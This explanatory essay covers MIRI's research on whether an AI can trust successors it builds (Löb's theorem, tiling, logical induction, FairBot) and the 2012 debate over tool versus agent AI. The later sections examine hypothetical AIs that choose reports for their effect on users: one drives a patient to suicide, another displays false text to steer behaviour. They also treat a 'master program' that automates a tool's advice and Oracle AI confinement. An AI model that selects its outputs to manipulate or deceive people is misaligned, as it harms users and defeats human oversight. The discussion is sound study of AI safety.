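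## How can an agent trust the successor it builds?

Finding a good goal would not be enough if the first AI lost it while building its successor. The Singularity Institute originally sought a theorem guaranteeing that a goal would survive any number of rewrites. When its researchers tried to state one in formal logic, they found that the most natural design for a cautious agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Much of MIRI's technical work over the next few years went into trying to get round this problem and several related puzzles.

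In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained why MIRI, an AI safety group, was working on logic. Engineers can already verify that a military drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement. They could not verify an artificial general this way, because a general running a whole war has to come up with plans that nobody foresaw. An AI that builds a more intelligent successor has the same difficulty. It can't check the successor by predicting everything it will do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore needs a reason to trust the successor's reasoning in general. MIRI started with formal logic because people use it when they want very high confidence, as with autopilot software. It still expected real agents to do most of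 their reasoning with probabilities.

### An agent that demands a proof

The basic model comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013). An agent "tiles" if it would approve of building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, meaning a fixed list of axioms and rules of proof. T includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, which here means that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing of importance. The agent is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. It might reason as follows:

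1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code, without knowing which actions the successor will take. The agent must prove step 2 inside T, but this is impossible, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does.

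### Löb's theorem

Let □φ stand for "there is a proof of φ in T", and let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves φ. Step 2 requires T to prove □φ → φ whenever φ says that some action is safe. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. The argument uses a self-referring sentence L, which amounts to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians can construct such sentences in any theory that contains arithmetic. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

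1. L ↔ (□L → φ), which is how L is defined.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because anyone with a proof of L can extend it to a proof of what L asserts.
3. □L → □□L, because T can check a proof of L and so prove that one exists.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L asserts.
7. □L, because lines 1 to 6 are a proof of L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

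The agent does not know in advance which actions its successor will find proofs for, so step 2 has to cover dangerous actions too. Let φ be the claim that some dangerous action is safe. If T proved □φ → φ, it would also prove φ, and the agent would be free to take the action. An agent that can vouch for its successor in this way can therefore "prove" that any action is safe. The agent could instead approve only actions it has already proved safe itself, but a successor limited to these would be pointless.

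### How trust runs out

Adding the axiom □φ → φ to T for every φ gives a stronger theory, T1. An agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T, which an agent that uses T cannot do. Repeating the step gives T2, T3 and so on, and an agent that uses one of these theories can approve a successor that uses the one before it. But each successor then has to use a weaker theory than its parent. An agent that starts with T1000 can approve at most 1,000 generations, which is less than three years if each generation lasts a day. The descendants also become worse at mathematics, since each theory proves things that the next one can't.

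Logicians can extend this sequence of theories to infinite levels, but starting at one doesn't help, because every descending path still ends after finitely many steps. From the lowest infinite level, for example, the first step down lands on a finite one.

### Partial remedies and their costs

Loosening the standard would let the agent rely on its successor's proofs, but it would also permit every action. Under the looser standard, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, so a proof of acceptability is enough by definition. T can therefore prove, for every action, that "if T proves that this action is acceptable, then it is acceptable." By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable, including the most destructive ones.

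Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid the descent. In one, each theory in an endless sequence T0, T1, T2, ... assumes that whatever the next theory proves is true. The simple version fails because all the theories have the same form, so adding one to every index turns a proof in T0 into a proof in T1. T0 can prove this, so it can use its trust in T1 to conclude that its own proofs are correct, which Löb's theorem rules out.

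They repaired this by attaching a condition to each link. Theory number n accepts the next theory's proofs only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the condition holds at every link, and each theory can prove it for any particular n. But the theories can't prove that it holds for all n at once, so they can't shift whole proofs upwards, and the collapse does not occur. The drawback is that T0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, a belief nobody would choose to give a real machine. This happens because T0 proves that the condition would lead to a contradiction if it held for every n, and therefore that it fails for some n.

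Another construction adds an unknown number k to the theory. As long as k is above zero, whatever the successor proves is true with k − 1 in place of k. Each generation lowers k by one, but no agent in the chain can tell its value. A mathematician outside the system can show that k may be arbitrarily large, but it is unclear what k would mean to the agent, or what it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory.

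The logician Nik Weaver responded within months, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver extended arithmetic with a predicate for what an agent is entitled to assert, which follows weaker rules than a truth predicate, and showed that the resulting systems can in effect verify their own soundness. Researchers have also found the obstacle well outside MIRI's models. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

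### Truth by degrees

Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested replacing truth with probability. In 1936 Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, because it could then form the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, presented the result of Christiano's idea as a "loophole" in that theorem.

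They wanted a function P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P itself. Let 'φ' be the name of the sentence φ inside the language. Their reflection principle is that, for all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The bounds can be arbitrarily close to 0.7, but the system need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

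That small allowance defeats the paradox. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses the sentence W, "you assign this statement a probability less than 30 per cent". If P(W) were 0.2, then by the reflection principle the system would assign probability 1 to P(W) being below 0.3. This is the same claim as W, so P(W) would have to be 1. If P(W) were 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to W being false, so P(W) would have to be 0. The only consistent value is 0.3. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(W) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and probability 0.3 to its being slightly below 0.3, which matches P(W).

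The proof that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once uses a fixed-point theorem. Each candidate P comes with a set of probability functions that describe it correctly, and the theorem guarantees that at least one candidate belongs to its own set. Yudkowsky writes that the group spent a week at a MIRI workshop proving that one version after another could not work, and found this one a day after the workshop was due to end. The mathematician John Baez wrote about the draft, and a reader noticed that the main theorem, as stated, covered only sentences that do not mention P, for which it was trivial. The proof did cover the other sentences, and the group corrected the statement.

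However, the result shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet worked out whether it would let an agent trust its successor. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that the result has an odd side effect, which is that the system gives probability zero to the ordinary whole numbers being the right interpretation of arithmetic. Let G be the sentence "P('G') is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of this, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. P(G) is therefore 1, which means the system is certain that P(G) is less than 1. But by the reflection principle it is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. So it is certain that the gap between P(G) and 1 is above zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction, which is impossible under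 the ordinary interpretation.

### Five dollars or ten?

An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to work out what would happen if it did and if it didn't. MIRI's researchers found that using proofs to work this out can go wrong even when the choice is as simple as possible.

Suppose a program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, but not both. The program knows its own code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the five it gets x, and if it takes the ten it gets y", and it acts on the first one it proves. The first statement it tries to prove is S: "if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

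If S has a proof, the program finds it and takes the five. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the program did not take the ten, and logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of S would therefore make S true. This argument can be formalized in the program's theory, so the theory proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The program then takes the five dollars without making a logical mistake.

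In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares traces such failures to a question that has no good answer yet. A deterministic program takes exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if it had taken another. One repair, called playing chicken with the universe, is to have the program immediately take any action it proves it won't take. A consistent theory then cannot prove that the program won't take the ten, so the argument for S fails.

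But *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a problem with programs that defy proofs. In its example, a troll will destroy a bridge if the agent crosses only because the agent's logic is inconsistent. If the agent had a proof that crossing was fatal and crossed anyway, its logic would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would act. So a proof that crossing is fatal would make crossing fatal. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is fatal, so it never crosses, even though the bridge is safe.

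Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement described a choice between a sure $5 and a bet that pays $10 unless some self-referring sentence is true. The sentence has a probability of 0.1, so the bet is worth $9. But an agent that satisfies the reflection principle may be almost certain that it will refuse the bet, which leaves its beliefs about what would happen if it accepted almost unconstrained. It can then believe that the sentence would probably be true if it accepted, and so take the $5.

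### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a much older puzzle from philosophy, a predictor shows someone an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the action physically brings about, recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in place, and whatever the closed box contains, taking both adds $1,000. Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* instead treats the choice as the output of a computation. The predictor reached its forecast by running something close to the same computation earlier. An agent that asks "what if this computation outputs 'one box'?" therefore has to change the answer in both places:

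| Output of the computation | Chance of the million | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |

The agent takes one box, but it does not treat every correlation this way. If a gene caused both a liking for coffee and headaches, refusing coffee would not prevent the headaches, because no copy of the agent's decision produces them.

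A defender of causal decision theory can answer that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. The case against the theory is stronger when the agent can rewrite itself. If such an agent learns on Monday that the predictor will scan its code on Tuesday, it has a good reason to turn itself into an agent that takes one box. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) argues that a decision theory that recommends replacing itself with another is in some sense inconsistent. It also does not tile, so its designers can't expect their work to last. The replacement would be flawed too. Rewriting the code on Monday can't causally affect a forecast based on a scan from Sunday, so the agent has no reason to change how it responds to that scan.

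Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, developed the idea into *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying can only lose it money. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), so the updateless agent pays.

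### Cooperation by proof

The prisoner's dilemma is a close relative of Newcomb's problem with two players. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so causal reasoning leads both to defect, even when the players are identical programs bound to make the same choice.

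In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that can read each other's source code before playing the game once. Economists already knew of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe but fragile, because two such programs defect if their code differs by even a single comment. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

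FairBot instead searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot. It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

Call the programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates and B the statement that FairBot 2 does. PA can prove the following:

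1. □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A.
2. □B → A, because FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the three lines above.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, first showed this in an unpublished draft. The theorem that stops an agent from vouching for its successor guarantees cooperation here, because a proof that both FairBots will cooperate is enough to make them do so. The same argument doesn't work for defection, since neither program looks for a proof of it. The two FairBots can also be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

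FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and take the extra point. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a second test by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to run that test in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because proving that FairBot would defect requires ruling out a false proof in PA that the defecting program cooperates.

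| Players | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| FairBot and a program that always defects | Both defect | 1 and 1 |
| FairBot and a program that always cooperates | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| PrudentBot and a program that always cooperates | PrudentBot defects | 3 and 0 |

The original proofs place no limit on how long a program may search for a proof. Andrew Critch removed this idealisation in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can only consider proofs up to a certain length. In research on multi-agent AI systems, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot argument and examines whether either player could gain by switching programs. A player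 who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because FairBot will not find a proof that the program cooperates. These results all require each player to be able to read the other's code and be sure that the other will run it, which people, companies and governments usually cannot offer.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Real agents will rarely have time to find a proof, so they need sensible beliefs about mathematical questions they have not settled. Someone who has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π is *logically uncertain* about it, because they already have all the information that determines the answer and lack only the time to work it out. Uncertainty about how an unseen coin landed is instead about a fact of the world, and only looking can resolve it.

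Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from "1 + 1 = 2", like every other mathematical truth. The rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different standard, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A theorem prover slowly establishes which sentences are true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a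 limited loss.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing the claim "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for distant digits of π. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sells one share in each claim collects 15 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. After 1,000 digits the profit is about $50, and it keeps growing. A logical inductor can't keep losing money this way, so its prices for digits it can't quickly calculate must approach 10 cents. The price of each claim must also settle down, because if it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining 20 cents each time.

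In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these (a computer can run them, and no efficient trader can exploit them) and proved that the other ten follow. Over time, a logical inductor's probabilities become logically consistent. It does not become certain of anything it can't prove. It also learns what it believes without running into the liar paradox, and comes to expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

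That last property matters for successors because a logical inductor can treat its own later opinions as good evidence, whereas a proof-based agent can't assume that whatever its successor proves is true. But this only covers trust in the same reasoner after it has had longer to think, not in a newly designed one with different code. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm wastes enormous amounts of computation. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't choose actions, so it doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem.

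### What was it for?

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objected that AI had recently succeeded by moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. He added that an agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without evidence, but to prove something about its surroundings it has to assume how likely various surroundings are. If those assumptions are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

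Soares and Fallenstein argued that models like FairBot and logical inductors, which MIRI did not claim anyone would build, clear up confusion about what a practical system is supposed to do. Their example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a calculating machine goes through a fixed series of steps, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but once programmers had the idea, they could see what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that practice had come before theory in many fields, but they thought theory had to come first where mistakes could kill people.

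The analogy would be more persuasive if later AI systems had approximated MIRI's models as chess programs approximated Shannon's. Chess programmers built tree searches, but developers of large language models train networks on data without starting from a theory of ideal reasoning. Hibbard's objection has therefore held up well as a description of how AI developed. It has less force against the negative results, which apply to any system that checks its successors by formal proof, however it was built. MIRI and its critics had already argued in 2013 over whether anyone would need such a system.

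### Trust without proofs

The original question has since become more practical. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the tiling paper alongside the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research.

Demski and colleagues returned to tiling, using agents that maximise expected utility and do not need proofs. They credit Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their first theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every observation it might make. They assume a fair world, where results depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent's code, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting anything. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

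Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has fixed all its responses in advance never has to trust a later self. They therefore consider an agent that chooses one response at a time. Suppose it has to choose twice between a red and a green button and can't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it may settle for red when it could have had $10. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that an agent won't do so, they have to assume that it never falls into such traps. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to look for weaker ones.

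They describe their theorems as sketches, still far from practical advice. Even the first theorem does not rule out rewriting, since an agent that is indifferent between two policies might choose either. It also leaves out the main reason for an AI to build a successor, which is to think faster or better. The agents in these theorems already find the best option by their own standards every time, so they would gain nothing from a smarter version of themselves.

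## Would a tool be safer than an agent?

Every agent in this mathematics chooses an action and then takes it. In a critique posted on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a *tool*. A tool works out what to do and shows the result to a person, who decides whether to do it. Karnofsky had been studying the institute for GiveWell, whose readers kept asking whether to give it money, and he decided not to recommend it.

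### Three objections

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligent AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, which 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He thought there was still a more than 90 per cent chance that switching it on would end as badly as switching on an unfriendly one.

Wei Dai had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security, even after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought this comparison understated the danger. The programmers might formalise their values correctly and only then discover that the values were disastrous. The AGI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after it had greatly changed its surroundings. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, only the intuition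 that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

His second objection was that the institute had ignored tools, and his third was that its scenario was much more specific than it looked. Like Hanson, Karnofsky doubted that there would be a sudden jump to AGI. He expected specialised AIs to overtake people in one field after another, until researchers had such good tools that any earlier theory of Friendliness was useless to them. He also doubted that developers would be able to separate intelligence from Friendliness. As far as he knew, the programmers of IBM's question-answering system Watson could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

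If the distinction matters in at most 10 per cent of futures, and a carefully designed Friendly AGI turns out well in at most 10 per cent of those, the institute's theory leads to a good outcome in at most 1 per cent of futures. Karnofsky gave both estimates but did not combine them. Some supporters had told him that even a tiny chance would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected that argument, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too.

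He therefore also asked whether the institute was good at its work. He found few endorsements from people with relevant expertise, and no commercial product or other outside test of its staff's belief that they were unusually rational. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group.

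### One line of code

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ask for a different route, print the one shown or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick the driver into a particular choice. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked like this, or that programmers could easily make it do so. Watson had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, for example, but it could instead display its leading answers with a score for each.

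He defined tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also produce a high P.

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, describes Tallinn as a major donor to the institute. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), consists of a phone call and about six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and said that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply at all to what actually happened. In the emails, Karnofsky wrote out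 a "Google Maps AGI" as a short program. In simplified form, it is:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The program turns the user's request into a goal, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and keeps the action with the highest score. It is a tool only because its last line is `report(best_action)`. If a programmer changed that line to `execute(best_action)`, the program would be an agent.

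Suppose a route-planning program finds three routes to a hospital, which take 30, 34 and 45 minutes. The quickest passes a school just as lessons end, which nobody has told the program to consider. A driver who sees the map can choose the 34-minute route, but a car that automatically takes the quickest route will drive past the school. The tool and the agent make the same scoring mistake, but the tool gives a person a chance to catch it. The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* gives a more drastic example, in which an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" might come up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. Anyone could tell which plan to reject. The protection is much weaker when a plan is too complicated for a reader to spot its flaws.

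### Tools and oracles

The institute usually answered proposals of this kind by saying that people had already considered them under the name Oracle AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They examine various methods of controlling such a system and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

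In 2011 Karnofsky was willing to call his program a form of oracle. By 2012 he insisted that it was different from an oracle, because he thought Armstrong and colleagues assumed an oracle would have its own goal.

| System | What it does | Does it pursue a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculates the best action and displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives | No |
| Oracle | Answers questions and acts in no other way | The definition leaves this open |
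| Agent | Calculates the best action and carries it out | Yes |

An oracle is defined only by its outward behaviour, while a tool is also defined by how it arrives at its output. Two systems could therefore give identical answers to every test question, even if one prints the result of a calculation and the other chooses its answers to bring about some outcome. Only the first would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Developers would need to understand how a system worked inside to know which kind they had. Karnofsky could assume they would, because he imagined people writing each step themselves.

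### Tallinn's master program

When Karnofsky asked which part of his program was dangerous, Tallinn chose the prediction function. He compared it to a rug under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems. Tallinn argued that the function would need the abilities of a full AGI to predict the results of any action better than people can. He asked what would happen if someone gave such a system an extremely hard question, and what would stop it from doing harm while finding the answer. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that a computer could do the same by applying a formula to a fixed set of data. He added that the tool could recommend collecting more data if that would help.

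That is a good reply for a formula, but it is less convincing for a system that has to design experiments or write new programs to find its answer, because such a system takes many steps before it displays anything.

Tallinn's other main argument, about the last line, was that even if the tool itself was harmless, anyone could connect it to a trivial "master program" that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried out the answer. Tallinn imagined one that kept querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competition would also push developers to automate this step, since a tool is idle whenever it is waiting for a person.

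Karnofsky agreed that it would probably be easy to add such a loop. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, mainly because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. But he thought the institute's research would not prevent this, because a greedy or malicious user would ignore it. He did not expect responsible people to build the loop. Google was already testing self-driving cars when he wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless someone connects the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

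Tallinn and Karnofsky ended by disagreeing about probabilities. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as at least 99 per cent confidence that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 per cent because the claim had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent after considering other evidence.

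For three independent conditions to hold together with 99 per cent probability, each must be about 99.7 per cent likely. If each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all three hold is only 73 per cent. A year later Karnofsky criticised the institute's scenario for the same fault. But his case for tools doesn't need such high probabilities, because tools could be worth pursuing at 73 per cent, or much less, if they were safer than the alternative. He needed near-certainty only for the stronger claim that the institute's work was worthless.

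### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The reply has four parts:

1. *The same people would have to build it.* A safe tool and a safe agent need much the same insights, so the institute's work would not be wasted if tools proved to be the better choice.
2. *Tools have hidden dangers of their own.* "Show the user a plan" sounds harmless in English, but a programmer has to turn it into mathematics.
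3. *Tools are not the obvious solution.* The institute was therefore not negligent in failing to discuss them.
4. *The choice requires specialists.* Someone has to study full time which designs are safer, as people do for the pricing of financial options.

On the first point, Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that an expert in optimising orange sales can't help a company that sells bananas. Any powerful planner needs a model of the world, and its programmers need a way to identify the user within that model. This problem, which de Blanc had studied with his corridor example, arises whether the planner displays its plans or executes them. Yudkowsky conceded that a tool that never modified itself would spare its builders some of the work.

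For the third, he listed people who had thought about the future of AI without proposing tools, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Vernor Vinge. The leading AI textbook gave three and a half pages to the risks and did not mention tools as an obvious solution. He also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them, but most code runs without human input because getting it would take too long or add too little.

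The list of names is a defense against the charge that the institute was negligent, but it is not evidence that tools are unsafe. The point about software matters more, because Karnofsky had based his argument that AGI would probably begin as a tool on the habits of software developers.

### Four unexplained components

Yudkowsky's second part contains most of the technical argument. He called four components of the Google Maps AGI "magical," meaning that nobody had yet explained how they worked.

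The first part has to understand what the user wants. Karnofsky's program does this in its opening line, which contains the whole problem of specifying human goals. The second part is the model of the world that predicts the result of each action.

The third is the planner. The program checks every possible action, which no real program could do. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. A practical planner, such as Google Maps, has to search selectively, so its answer depends on both the goal and which plans its method finds easily.

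Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much work the search might involve. Checking whether a series of moves solves the cube is easy, but it took researchers decades of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. Running ordinary human planning on a faster machine could not produce such a method. To surpass human experts on problems like this, a tool would have to do original research and write its own programs, so its first step would no longer be the simple calculation that Karnofsky had described.

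The fourth component explains the result to the user. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. In Yudkowsky's other example, a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted, so the user has to take the answer on trust.

But people can sometimes test a recommendation without understanding it. They could make the protein in a laboratory and test it on cells, then animals, then patients, as they do with drugs they only partly understand. This supports Karnofsky's preference for experiment over theory. The approach fails for a plan that people can carry out only once, such as a reorganisation of the world economy, or one whose harm appears too late to reverse.

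### An accurate report that does harm

The designers might try to solve the problem of explanation by making the tool prefer plans and reports that people understand. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of this with a case he adapted from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool predicts that the patient will soon die, and rates the prediction as 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient reads this, despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction comes true only because the patient read it.

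This can happen if the tool chooses its reports by how accurate they will turn out to be. A tool that instead chose reports by their results might display something false if believing it would make the user act in a way that scored well. One that chose reports to make the user happy might persuade the user to take drugs. In each case the program only displays text, but displaying it is an action because the program chose the text for its effect on a person.

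Karnofsky replied that his tool would display its results by a fixed procedure that did not serve any goal, just as a map program draws the same line for a given route whatever the driver might do about it. The procedure would not favor reports that drove the patient to despair, though it might still display one by accident.

Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a complicated plan. Every action has too many effects to list usefully, so the tool has to select which ones to mention. Suppose two plans would both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Unless the tool takes into account that people value music, it may describe the plans as equivalent. A good summary therefore requires much of the knowledge of human values that tools were supposed to make unnecessary. But the tool doesn't have to *want* the grandmother to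 keep her music, so the example shows that tools are hard to build well, not that they would deceive anyone.

### What each side conceded

In the comments on the reply, Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise by applying his idea to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal reward maximiser. Programmers would have AIXI compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. If the policy looked destructive, they would change the program and try again. Once a policy looked safe, they would carry it out themselves, and they would automate more of the process only after many good results.

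Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not fill this role. It scores only what it observes, so nobody can give it a goal about the outside world, a problem he called unsolved for AI in general. It also uses every computable model of its surroundings, so its predictions might come from a mixture of models that no person could interpret, and its plans are just strings of output signals.

Karnofsky accepted that these difficulties were not trivial and sounded very hard as Yudkowsky had described them. He also found it plausible that AGI would require a substantially different approach from normal software. But he did not accept that this favoured proving safety in advance. Developers of ordinary software had repeatedly found useful ways to display calculations that nobody could follow directly, and he saw no reason why they would become unable to do so. He asked for examples of existing programs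 where this approach had failed and something closer to advance proof was necessary. A commenter suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code.

The argument for specialists did not persuade him either. If ordinary development was the safer route, safety would depend mainly on how carefully developers followed it, and it was unclear what a separate team of Friendliness experts would add.

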